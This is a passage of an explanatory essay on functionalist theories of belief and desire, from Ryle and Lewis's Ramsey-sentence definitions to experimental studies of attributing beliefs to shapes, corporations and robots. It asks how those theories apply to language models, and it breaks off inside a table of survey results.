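# Attributing beliefs and desires by the role they play, in people and in computer systems

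## What it means to define belief and desire by their role

Functionalism is a family of views about the mind on which a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in the system that has it, whatever the state consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes this functional role as the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, to other mental states and to behaviour. Philosophers developed the idea mainly with people and animals in mind, but it doesn't restrict belief to creatures with brains, so it is a natural starting point for asking whether a computer system believes or wants anything.

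### One ordinary explanation

Ana takes an umbrella when she leaves the house, because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. Nobody needs training to give or accept this explanation.

Ana believes that it will rain, and she desires that she stay dry. Philosophers call both states propositional attitudes, meaning states directed at something that a "that" clause can express. The part after "that" gives the content of the attitude. Attitude and content vary independently. For example, a farmer who hopes that it will rain has a different attitude from Ana's belief, but with the same content.

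The word "belief" covers more here than it does in ordinary talk. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Believing something in this sense doesn't imply doubt or long reflection. A person can also have only a few of their beliefs in mind at once, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief notes. For example, Ana still believes that it will rain while she hunts for her keys.

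Beliefs and desires also differ in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls "direction of fit". A belief has to match the world, so Ana's belief is false if the sky stays clear. If she gets soaked, her desire is unsatisfied but not false, because it is the world that has to match the desire.

Folk psychology is the philosophers' name for the shared, mostly unspoken principles by which people explain and predict one another's actions in terms of beliefs and desires. One of these principles is that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if we know that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at the party, we predict that Jay will stay away. Philosophers long disagreed about whether such explanations name causes. Many, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein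 and Elizabeth Anscombe, held that a person's reasons make sense of an action without causing it. Most now think that reasons are also causes, largely because of Donald Davidson's work, and defining belief by its causal role assumes this view.

How a person acts on a belief depends on her desires and her other beliefs, so believing that it will rain can't simply be an inclination to take an umbrella. If Ana believes it will rain but enjoys walking in the rain, she leaves her umbrella at home. If she expects rain and wants to stay dry but thinks the umbrella is broken, she takes a coat. She may also carry an umbrella when she expects no rain, because she is returning it to a friend.

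Speech is no more reliable as a test of what someone believes. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, imagines two people who both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland and are asked a yes-or-no question about it on a quiz show, with a million dollars at stake. They will answer differently if one of them suspects a trick or thinks the money would be corrupting.

### Ryle's dispositions

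In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle treated belief as a disposition, a way that something is apt to behave in suitable conditions, as brittle glass is apt to break. When we say that the glass broke because it was brittle, we are describing how it was apt to behave when something hit it, not naming a second event alongside the blow of the stone. Ryle thought that explanations by belief work in the same way.

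Ryle put "believe" among the words for dispositions that show themselves in many kinds of act. A cigarette-smoker's disposition shows itself in roughly one kind of act, smoking, but a solicitor drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures. It would be silly to suppose that the solicitor must also carry out a separate activity of "solicitoring" behind locked doors. Ryle thought that philosophers who looked for a private act or state of believing were making the same mistake.

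Ryle's main example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells people so, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it, but also skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters. The phrase "thin ice" would come into the description of each of these. Another of his examples is a gardener who expects rain, and so leaves the watering-can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. The gardener may also tell himself that rain is coming, but Ryle argued that he still expects rain in the intervals between these forecasts. The expecting therefore cannot consist in the forecasts, which are only some of the things it leads him to do. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, compares this kind of disposition to what a bank statement expresses, which is an indefinitely large system of interlocked if-thens about what the bank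 will pay out, honour and charge.

Ryle can answer anyone who demands a single behaviour for each belief, but he has less of an answer about desire. Peter Geach objected in 1957, in a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, that the gardener's conduct looks like expecting rain only because we assume he wants the garden to flourish. A corrupt servant who wanted it ruined could also expect rain but act differently. Ryle partly concedes the point when he remarks that someone who knows the ice is thin will tend to skate warily if they also care how thick it is. Once the definition of believing mentions wanting, it is no longer about behaviour alone, and a parallel definition of wanting will have to mention beliefs. Roderick Chisholm had raised a similar worry, and philosophers call this charge of circularity the Chisholm-Geach objection.

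How serious this objection is for Ryle depends on what he was trying to do. He never promised to translate each belief into a complete list of behaviours, and he remarked that "knows French" is a vague expression but mostly no less useful for that. Still, something has to determine which behaviours belong on an open-ended list, and for a belief about rain, that depends partly on what the believer wants.

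### Jones's theory and Armstrong's formula

Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), suspected a circle in a different place, because explaining what makes non-habitual behaviour intelligent seems to require mentioning thinking. He set out an alternative through a story about imagined ancestors whose language describes only public objects and their public properties. They have no words for thoughts, but they can talk about dispositions because they can say what would happen if something else did. They can also say what one another's words mean and whether a statement is true, and they have begun to make up rough theories about unobserved things to explain observed ones.

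Then a genius called Jones notices that people act intelligently in silence as well as when they talk their way through a task. To explain this, he supposes that people have inner episodes resembling speech, and that audible speech is the last stage of a process that begins with these episodes. On his theory, when a hungry person says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, the inner counterpart of the sentence, rather than the sound, causes the eating, given the hunger. Jones uses speech only as a model, and he specifies that the inner episodes involve no hidden tongue and make no sound. But because spoken sentences are about things, he takes the inner episodes to be about things too, which is how they get their content.

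Thoughts in Jones's theory have the same standing as molecules in a theory of gases. He introduces them by what they explain, without defining them in terms of behaviour or nerve cells, and leaves open the possibility that they are events in the brain. Behaviour is then evidence for thoughts, whereas Ryle took talk of a mind to be about how a person conducts parts of that behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* calls the theory "proto-functionalist". The theory accounts for only some mental states, because Jones's thoughts are episodes that happen at a time, whereas Ana's belief lasts while her mind is on her keys.

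David Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) extended the causal idea to mental states in general. Armstrong held that a mental state is primarily a "state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". He added that some mental states are also apt to result from a certain sort of stimulus. Ana's belief would then be a state that a dark sky or a forecast tends to produce and that tends to produce precautions against rain. Armstrong kept Ryle's link between mind and behaviour but made the mental state a real inner cause. He left it to science to find out which state of the nervous system that cause is.

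Godfrey-Smith argues that the formula has the same problem as Ryle's account, because a belief on its own does not tend to bring about any particular kind of behaviour, not even as a tendency that other states sometimes block. Armstrong had partly recognised this difficulty in the case of perception. He compared perceiving to acquiring a key, which lets its owner open a door but does not make them go through it. A baby who can see the difference between a green block and a blue one can sort them if it wants to. This is sensible, but Godfrey-Smith points out that it abandons the idea of a state apt to bring about particular behaviour.

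Godfrey-Smith suggests starting from a person's whole profile of beliefs and desires. The closest a single belief then comes to being a disposition is something like a mathematical function, which takes most of the rest of the person's psychology as input and gives a disposition to behave as output. For example, someone who believes it will rain, wants to stay dry and trusts their umbrella is disposed to take it. If they loved wet weather instead of wanting to stay dry, the same belief would produce a different disposition. Some desires may not depend on the rest of a person's psychology in this way. Godfrey-Smith mentions the desire to shut one's eyes, which aims only at that act.

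### Four views that are easy to confuse

Behaviourists, two kinds of functionalist and interpretationists all look at much the same conduct when they decide what Ana believes. They disagree about whether taking the umbrella is only evidence of her belief, as a high thermometer reading is only evidence of a fever, or part of what it is to have the belief.

Logical behaviourists hold that statements about mental states mean the same as statements about behavioural dispositions. Philosophers usually classify Ryle as a logical behaviourist, though Fisher (2022), in *The Two Davids and Australian Materialism*, points out that Ryle did not think his treatment worked for sensations.

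Machine functionalism comes from Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s. Block, in *What is functionalism*, illustrates its idea of a state with a two-state machine that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. If the machine is in the first state and receives a 1, it outputs "Odd" and moves to the second. If it is in the second and receives a 1, it outputs "Even" and returns to the first. Being in the first state is nothing more than having these relations to the input, the outputs and the other state, so the machine's parts could be gears or transistors.

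In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. A table gives, for each state and each set of sensory inputs, the probability of every next state and every movement. Since anything fits some such table, he added that the organism's table must be of the right kind, probably with something like a ranking of preferences and something like a method of learning from experience. On this proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Ana's belief is a disposition to take an umbrella if she looks at the weather report and is also in the state of wanting to stay dry. This answers the objection about desire but raises a new problem, because a state in the table is the total state of the system at a moment, while Ana has many beliefs and desires at once.

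Putnam explicitly offered an empirical hypothesis about what pain is, not an analysis of the concept. Analytic functionalists do analyze mental concepts. They hold that ordinary mental words mean "the state that occupies such-and-such a role in folk psychology", so common knowledge defines the role and science finds the state that occupies it. According to Fisher, Armstrong and David Lewis reached this position independently and at almost the same time. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) gave a method for defining all the mental words together. A standing worry is that common knowledge describes these roles in too little detail, so that something without a mind might fit the description, such as the economy of Bolivia in Ned Block's example.

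Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of it as a rational agent assigns to it. They do not start from an inner state that fills the role. Davidson pictured the interpreter as someone making sense of a stranger's speech, and Dennett as someone predicting a system's behavior by treating it as rational.

| View | What Ana's belief that it will rain consists in | What counts as evidence for it |
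|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Her dispositions to act and speak in certain ways | What she does and says, and what she would do in other conditions |
| Machine functionalism | A state with the right place in the table that correctly describes her as a whole | Her behaviour, as a sign of how her states are organised, and psychological theory |
| Analytic functionalism | An inner state that occupies the role common knowledge gives to that belief | Her behaviour, and any finding about which inner states cause it |
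| Interpretationism | The fact that the best interpretation of her as a rational agent includes it | The whole pattern of her conduct and circumstances |

People confuse these views because behaviour appears in every row of the last column. The views can lead to different conclusions when someone can examine the internal causes of that behaviour. After a discovery about the causes of Ana's behaviour, an analytic functionalist could conclude that she lacks the belief after all. A behaviourist would have no reason to withdraw the attribution unless the discovery also changed our view of what she would do.

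### What a language model is

We can often look inside a computer system. The question of belief now arises most sharply for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Given "The forecast says rain, so Ana took her", a good model gives "umbrella" a high probability.

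The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, sometimes more, which engineers call weights. During training, a computer runs the model on a large amount of text, compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the weights fit the patterns in the text. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of helpful conversation, judgements of which answers are better, and tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result. The weights normally stay fixed when the public uses the model.

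The prompt is the text the model receives on a given occasion. It may include a user's question, the conversation so far and instructions from the developer. The computer turns each piece of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which uses the weights to compute new lists from the old ones. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal activity, and they change with every prompt while the weights stay the same. Researchers can record and alter this activity while the model runs. The last layer produces the probabilities of possible next words. The program uses them to pick a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer piece by piece.

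Developers can connect a model to tools, which are other programs such as a web search, a calendar or a system for running code. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. Engineers call a model that works through a task in this loop an agent. If Ana asks an agent to plan her afternoon, its first output may be a request for the weather forecast. The forecast comes back as text, and the next output may be a calendar entry that moves her walk to a drier hour.

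## Defining "believes" and "wants" from common knowledge

David Lewis avoided the circle in Ryle's account by defining "believes" and "wants" together. He took the technique from the philosophy of science. In 1929 Frank Ramsey had shown how to remove the new words from a scientific theory while keeping every consequence that could be stated in words people already understood. Lewis worked out his own version in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and applied it to the mind two years later.

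### The detective's story

Lewis introduces the method with a murder mystery. A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room of a country house to explain the death of Mr Body. He tells them that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Body. X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and just as the bomb went off X fired three shots into the study.

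The listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" used like this before, and the detective never explains them. They still understand him, because each name stands for whoever fills a certain role in the story. X is whoever was Body's partner, handed over the pipe and fired the shots. If the listeners learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, it follows logically from what "X" meant that X is Plum.

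Lewis calls a theory's new words its T-terms and the words we already understood its O-terms. O-terms can be of any kind, and don't have to describe things we can observe.

1. Join all the statements of the theory with "and" to make one long sentence, the postulate. Lewis writes it T[t], where t stands for the T-terms in a fixed order. For the detective, t is the trio of names "X", "Y" and "Z".
2. Replace each T-term with a variable, using the same variable wherever the same term occurs. The result, T[x], is a description that a given trio of people may or may not fit. A trio that fits it realises the theory.
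3. Put "there are some x such that" in front. This gives the Ramsey sentence, ∃x T[x], which means that some trio or other did all these things. It contains no T-terms, but it implies exactly the same statements in the old vocabulary as the postulate does.
4. Strengthen "there are some x" to "there is exactly one x", since the detective spoke as if each name had one bearer.
5. Read off the definition: t = the x such that T[x]. "X" names the first member of the only trio that fits the story, "Y" the second and "Z" the third.

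The names refer to nothing if no trio fits or if two do. In the first case they are like "the moon of Venus", since Venus has no moon, and in the second they are like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two. Such phrases still have a meaning, because we know what they would name if the planets had been different.

To apply this to the mind, Lewis treats common-sense psychology as if someone had invented it as a theory. The mental words are the T-terms. The postulate consists of platitudes about how sensory stimuli, mental states and movements cause one another, and others such as "toothache is a kind of pain". Lewis admits only platitudes that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. He doesn't think mental words really entered the language this way. He calls the story a myth, the same one Sellars told about Jones, and says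 it is a good myth if our mental words mean what they would have meant had it been true.

### Two words and three platitudes

The full list of platitudes would be very long, but a tiny made-up version shows how the definition works. Suppose that folk psychology had only two mental terms, "the belief that it will rain" and "the desire to stay dry", and only three platitudes:

1. A forecast of rain tends to cause the belief that it will rain.
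2. The desire to stay dry tends to make its owner take shelter when drops start to fall.
3. The belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry together tend to make their owner pick up an umbrella.

Replacing the mental terms with variables gives T[x, y]: a forecast of rain tends to cause x, y tends to make whoever has it take shelter when it starts to rain, and x and y together tend to make whoever has them pick up an umbrella.

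A hypothetical small wheeled robot has two internal switches, A and B. Switch A turns on when the robot's radio receives a forecast of rain. Switch B turns on when someone leaves the battery cover open. If B is on and drops land on a sensor, the robot rolls under the nearest roof, whether or not A is on. If both switches are on, its arm picks up an umbrella. The switches have no other effects.

| States put in place of x and y | Platitude 1 | Platitude 2 | Platitude 3 |
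|---|---|---|---|
| x = A on, y = B on | True | True | True |
| x = B on, y = A on | False: forecasts don't turn on B | False: with only A on, the robot stays out in the rain | True |
| x = A on, y = A on | True | False | False |
| x = B on, y = B on | False | True | False |

Only the first pair fits. The third platitude fits either order, because both switches contribute to picking up the umbrella. The order still matters because forecasts switch A on, while B sends the robot under a roof. By the toy definition, having A on is the belief and having B on is the desire.

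The definition avoids the circle that Chisholm and Geach complained of, because it mentions forecasts, drops, umbrellas and causing, but neither belief nor desire. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, calls this kind of definition a package deal. With three mental names L, M and N, M would be the second state in whichever trio of states together occupies the role for all three.

Someone could object that "take shelter" and "pick up an umbrella" bring mental words back in, since they describe actions done for a purpose. Lewis suggests that we can describe kicking a ball to a teammate without mentioning purposes, by saying that the body moved so that, with a ball and a teammate suitably placed, the ball would have ended up within the teammate's reach. This description would be just as true of a mindless contraption thrashing about in free fall. Similarly, the robot's arm moves so that an umbrella,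 if there were one in the stand, would end up in its grip.

The robot doesn't really believe it will rain. Ana would stop expecting rain if she learned the forecast was for another city, and a clear sky would surprise her, but nothing like this is true of switch A. The robot satisfies only three of the many platitudes, and some philosophers think that even a system that satisfied all of them could lack beliefs if it had the wrong internal workings.

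### When the fit is imperfect

Suppose the detective has made one small mistake, and Y went to the attic at 11:37, not 11:17. Then his story, as he told it, is true of nobody, but "X", "Y" and "Z" still name people. Lewis says the names should go to the nearest realisation of the theory, provided it is near enough and nearer than any other.

He also allows for mistakes in the platitudes themselves. Instead of joining all of them with "and", he suggests a cluster, which is a long "or" statement whose alternatives are all the conjunctions of most of them. Suppose we add a fourth platitude, that the desire to stay dry tends to make its owner go round puddles. If "most" means at least three out of four, a pair of states has to satisfy platitudes 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 4, or 1, 3 and 4, or 2, 3 and 4. The robot rolls straight through puddles, but A and B in the right order still satisfy the first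 alternative. In the wrong order they satisfy only platitude 3, so they satisfy none of the alternatives.

Lewis accepted that "near enough" is vague. His example is "dephlogisticated air", a name chemists gave to oxygen when they thought burning released a substance called phlogiston. He supposed there is no fact about whether the name refers to oxygen or to nothing.

Lewis changed his mind about what a term names when two states fill its role equally well. In 1972 he thought it names nothing. By 1994 he preferred to say, at least in some cases, that it is ambiguous between them. The robot may have two such states. If a wire carries the signal from switch A to the arm, then a current in the wire is also caused by rain forecasts and, together with B, leads to picking up the umbrella. The later view seems more sensible here, since it would be odd if adding a wire removed a belief.

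Raatikainen's *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, a critique of the programme that grew out of Lewis's method, raises a more technical problem about Ramsey sentences. If a theory implies nothing false in the old vocabulary, and the variables can stand for any collections of things, then its Ramsey sentence is almost trivially true as long as the world contains enough objects. It would then be far too easy to find something that plays the role of belief. But Lewis had insisted in 1970 that the old words keep their ordinary meaning even when we apply them to hidden things, and in the robot's case one of those words is "cause". A rain forecast doesn't tend to cause an arbitrary collection of objects, so such a collection can't stand in for switch A. The definition of belief therefore seems fairly safe from this objection, though it depends heavily on our already understanding causation.

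The toy example also treats the belief that it will rain as a separate term. A theory built this way would need a term for every possible belief, and there are infinitely many. In a footnote, Lewis proposes that there is one state of belief, which relates people to propositions much as temperature relates objects to numbers. On this view, we use propositions to keep track of the different belief states, and the platitudes are generalisations about all those states.

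Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gives some generalisations of this kind. Anyone who fears that p wants it not to be the case that p. Anyone who hopes that p and discovers that p is pleased that p. A more useful one for Ana's case is that someone who wants p, believes that q would bring p about, and is able to bring q about will bring q about, barring conflicting desires or a preferred strategy. If p is Ana's staying dry and q is her carrying an umbrella, this generalisation can replace the third platitude. Churchland compares these laws to the law that an object of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m, which covers every mass and force without a separate clause for each, just as the psychological laws cover every proposition.

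### What is normal for a kind

So far the method looks for the states that play the right roles in one system. This gives the wrong answer for unusual individuals. Lewis imagined a madman whose pain has strange causes and effects, so no state of his plays the ordinary role of pain. Lewis thought the madman could still be in pain, and he later extended the point to belief and desire.

Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, compares mental states to the states of a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this type. If a 58C with a manufacturing fault were in the same state, we would still say it had that number in register 17, even though the state has different effects in that machine. Likewise, a man might count as wanting fame because he is in the state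 that plays the role of wanting fame in other people, even if it doesn't play that role in him.

On this view, a belief is the state that typically occupies the role of belief in members of a kind. Different states can occupy that role in different kinds, and Lewis was willing to count currents on a silicon chip or the jangling of a huge collection of beer cans if they occupied the right roles. But it isn't always clear which kind an individual should be compared with. Eric Schwitzgebel's *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) lists four considerations that Lewis gave: the kind might (1) be us, since "pain" is our word, (2) include the individual, (3) be one in which the individual is not exceptional, or (4) be a natural kind such as a species. An ordinary person in pain meets all four. A Martian whose pain has a different physical basis meets all except the first, which is good enough.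 The madman fails the third because he is exceptional among humans, but he is still one of us.

Lewis accepted that there may be no fact about what someone believes when these considerations conflict. He also admitted that his view is awkward, because Karl's beliefs seem to be a matter of how things are with Karl, not of what causes what in other people. He called his position a compromise and argued that the dependence on other people is limited because exceptional cases have to be rare. This works well for the calculators, since we can learn from their shared design what is normal for a 58C. But if a system is the only one of its kind, there is no wider population to correct for its quirks, and only its own workings can determine what it believes.

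### A theory nobody has written down

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* associates Lewis with the view that folk psychology consists of the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people are inclined to endorse. This fits what he wrote in 1972, but by 1994 he had given up that view and thought that our knowledge of folk psychology is tacit, like our knowledge of grammar. An English speaker can hear that "Ana her umbrella has taken" is wrong without being able to state the rule. Similarly, we can usually tell whether an explanation of someone's behaviour makes sense, but we can't state the principles we are using. Lewis added in a note that finding these principles takes more than gathering platitudes.

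In a 1973 letter quoted in Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis says that a principle belongs to the theory if an ordinary person could recognise it as something they had believed all along, once someone had formulated and explained it. So the principles can be subtle, and a theorist can state them in technical language that most people never use.

Many of these principles concern rationality. People tend to do what serves their desires according to their beliefs, and to change their beliefs when they get new evidence. Elliott argues that Lewis didn't mean that only a perfectly rational being has beliefs, though critics often read him that way. Lewis's own words support Elliott. Lewis thought that mathematical models of ideal reasoning describe standards we would like to meet, and that we cut corners because those standards demand far too much memory and calculation. In folk psychology,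 we attribute to people only "a modicum of rationality". For example, we expect Ana to take an umbrella when she thinks it will rain, but we don't expect her to work out the exact probability at which carrying it becomes worthwhile. A definition built on these modest standards allows for many mistakes. It also helps us choose which contents to assign to someone's states, since an assignment can't be right if it makes no sense at all of Ana's behaviour.

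If the theory is tacit, it is hard to say exactly what it contains. Raatikainen doubts that there is any sufficiently stable and shared set of platitudes. Even if a community collectively had one, any particular member, including the philosopher writing the definition, might know only part of it. Stephen Stich and Kelby Mason raise a similar difficulty in *Folk Psychology and Tacit Theories*, where they press a defender of the method to say what folk psychology is supposed to be.

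Lewis agreed that there is no official list. In *Naming the Colours* (1997), he discusses a similar folk theory about colours and says that nobody has an authoritative version of a tacit theory. We therefore have no sharp way to tell what belongs to it, and he didn't think there was a hidden fact to discover. This makes our mental words a little indefinite, but he thought that was harmless within limits.

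Lewis could be relaxed about exactly which platitudes go on the list because he used clusters. Someone who includes the platitude about puddles and someone who leaves it off will both identify switch A as the belief, as long as they both allow for a few failures. This is a good reply for ordinary adults, whose states would satisfy almost any reasonable list. It helps much less with a system that satisfies about half of the platitudes, because the answer may depend on which ones we count as central, and the method doesn't specify which those are. Evidence about how people use the words could help to decide. Lewis said in 1972 that his hypothesis about their meaning was open to test, and admitted, "I have not tested it".

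### Whether two people can share a belief

Ana and her neighbour Tom both look at the sky and conclude that it will rain. Tom believes that his tomatoes need water, so he goes outside to open the lid of his water butt. Ana has no such belief. If the role of a belief includes its relations to all of a person's other states, Tom's belief about the rain seems to have a different role from Ana's, and a role-based definition would count it as a different belief. Hardly any two people would then ever believe the same thing, and we couldn't explain why two people act alike by saying that they share a belief.

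This is a worry about holism, the view that what a state is depends on its place in a whole network. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker lists holism among the recurring issues in debates about how thoughts and words get their content.

Part of the answer is that the platitudes are conditional. They describe what a belief tends to cause in combination with other states, without requiring anyone to have those states. Ana's belief would lead her to open the water butt if she were worried about tomatoes, and Tom's would lead him to take an umbrella if he minded getting wet. The two beliefs have different effects because Ana and Tom differ in other ways. It also helps that the definition concerns what is typical of a kind, so we can ignore Tom's peculiarities to some extent.

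Lewis's later work makes the problem look worse again. He came to think that the basic unit might be a person's entire system of beliefs and desires, and Ana and Tom are never in the same total state. In *Reduction of Mind* he compares a system of beliefs to a map. A map can show that the Melbourne suburb of Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, but no piece of the paper shows only this. If minds are like maps, Lewis says, "beliefs" is a bogus plural, and people have beliefs the way they have the blues or the mumps.

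The map also suggests a reply. A street map and a railway map can both show Collingwood to the east of Fitzroy, though they have little else in common. Ana and Tom can agree about the rain in the same sense: each has a system of beliefs according to which it will rain. But we then have to understand some familiar explanations differently. In the robot, switch A was a separate part with its own effects. If Ana's mind is more like a map, then her whole system of beliefs causes her to take the umbrella, and "because she thinks it will rain" picks out the relevant feature of that system. Lewis thought folk psychology leaves open whether the system divides into separate parts.

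The definition doesn't specify how much of the role two people have to share to have the same belief. If Tom thought that rain was a kind of smoke and never made anything wet, we might hesitate to say that he believed it would rain. But this case is unusual, and the definition doesn't have to be more precise than the ordinary word "believes".

### Whether the theory could be false

Lewis's method defines the mental words together, so if nothing comes close to realising folk psychology, "belief", "desire" and the rest all name nothing, just as "phlogiston" names nothing. Churchland argued that this may well be the case. He defended eliminative materialism, the thesis that common-sense psychology is so badly false that a completed neuroscience will replace it without identifying beliefs with anything in the brain.

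He made three charges against folk psychology. First, it explains very little. It offers almost no account of mental illness, sleep, creative imagination, visual illusions, or how someone catches a ball on the run. He thought learning was especially hard for it to explain, because it treats learning as storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, which infants must first learn to do. Second, it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, so we are scarcely better than Sophocles at using it to explain people. Third, it doesn't connect with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one growing account of human beings, and beliefs and desires have no obvious place in it.

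A popular quick objection is that eliminative materialism refutes itself, since nobody can assert it without believing it. Churchland answers with an imagined seventeenth-century debate. One person argues that there is no such thing as vital spirit, the substance that was supposed to make living things alive. An opponent replies that if this were true, the speaker would be dead and their words would be noise. The opponent has assumed that the old theory of life is correct, and Churchland thinks the objection to eliminative materialism makes the same mistake about meaning.

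Churchland's most pointed argument is against functionalism itself. Alchemists held that four spirits gave substances their properties, and that one of them, called mercury, made metals shiny and able to melt. When modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have claimed that containing the spirit of mercury was a functional state, which anything is in if it reflects light, melts when heated and combines with other substances in the right way. Churchland argues that a functionalist defence is no evidence that folk psychology is true, because the same defence could have made alchemy seem basically right.

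Lewis replies that folk psychology is in far better shape than phlogiston theory. People could do all kinds of bizarre and unintelligible things at any moment, and folk psychology correctly predicts that they seldom will. He thinks we overlook this success because we are more interested in the questions folk psychology can't answer. Perhaps no state deserves the name "belief" perfectly, but some deserve it well enough.

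## Checking the definition against how people use the words

Lewis offered one piece of evidence for his account of what mental words mean. The platitudes of folk psychology have a "strong odor of analyticity" (they seem true by definition), and many philosophers have found behaviourism at least plausible. We should expect both if the platitudes give the words their meaning. But this is evidence about philosophers, while the hypothesis is about everyone who uses the words. If the hypothesis is right, ordinary people should be willing to say that something believes or wants when it seems to have a state with the right causes and effects, and hesitate when a large part of the role is missing.

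### Shapes that seem to fight

Some relevant evidence predates the hypothesis. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film about two and a half minutes long in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to three groups of undergraduate women.

The 34 women in the first group simply had to write down what happened in the film. One of them described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". All the others described the actions of living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, she escapes with one of them, and the other smashes up the room in a rage.

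The 36 women in the second group treated the shapes as people, as Heider and Simmel had told them to, but they also agreed closely about what the shapes were like. All but one used a word such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner and the disc has come to kill him. The shapes were the same in both versions, so the new stories must have come from the changed movements and their order. This fits a role-based definition, on which a fear or a desire depends on its causes and effects.

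Heider and Simmel asked for stories, and never asked whether the shapes had minds. Their results show which movements lead people to use mental words, but not whether people use them literally, so we can't conclude that anyone thought a cardboard triangle was really angry. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) calls an attribution of a mental state ironic when we don't sincerely think the thing has a mind, as when we follow the motives of a character in a novel. An attribution is unironic when we mean it literally and would stand by it if someone asked, as when we say that the dog is anxious about the thunder.

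### Corporations and robots

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz gave people ten sentences about an imaginary Acme Corporation and asked how natural each one sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences were about states such as believing, wanting and intending, and their average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five were about states that philosophers usually take to involve conscious experience, such as joy and pain, and their averages ranged from 2.1 to 4.7. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated the study with 51 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh. The sentence "Acme Corporation believes that its profit margin will soon increase" averaged 5.8, while the one about Acme feeling excruciating pain averaged 1.6.

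The word "feeling" seems to matter a lot. In another of Knobe and Prinz's experiments, people gave 6.1 to a sentence saying that Acme regrets a decision, but only 2.8 to one saying that it is feeling regret. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think what corporations are made of prevents them from being conscious, whatever functional roles their states have.

Sytsma and Machery objected that a corporation can't smile or laugh, so it doesn't have the whole role of joy either. They asked another 22 people about Acme's behaviour, and the average rating was 6.7 for building a new factory and 1.2 for eating a burrito. People clearly notice what companies can't do, and this alone might explain why they won't call one joyful. But the objection makes little difference to belief, since both sides agree that people readily say a corporation believes and wants things. People seem to apply these words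 without supposing that the corporation feels anything.

A robot makes a cleaner test because it could behave exactly like a person. In Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, Knobe describes a study in which Bryce Huebner told people about such a robot. They were willing to say that it believed triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted.

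People may still be using "believes" figuratively in these cases. "My car doesn't want to start" sounds natural, but hardly anyone means it literally. When people say that Acme believes something, they may just mean that its directors believe it. In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) measured brain activity while people predicted what groups and individuals would do, or read about their mental states. The regions associated with thinking about other minds were about as active for groups as for individuals. This suggests that people reason about a company much as they reason about a person. It doesn't show that they literally mean that Acme believes something, because they may reason about characters in a novel in the same way.

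### Knowing without believing

Other experiments have asked only about human beings, in cases where part of the usual role of belief is missing. For *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) wrote five stories, each about a person who has learned something but doesn't consistently act, speak or feel as if it were true. Passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison each read one story and said either whether the person in it knew the fact or whether the person believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

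| Person and fact | What fits believing it | What doesn't fit | Said "knows" | Said "believes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate: Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 | She has learned the date, and writes it in her exam | She can't recall it and thinks she is guessing | 87% | 37% |
| Ben: the bridge is closed | He read an email about it and planned another route | He absent-mindedly drives towards the bridge | 67% | 50% |
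| Juliet: athletes are as capable as her other students | She says so openly and has seen good evidence | She treats athletes as less intelligent | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie: only water will come out of the tap | She says the film about aliens in taps is unrealistic | She shouts in alarm when her friend turns on the tap | 83% | 30% |
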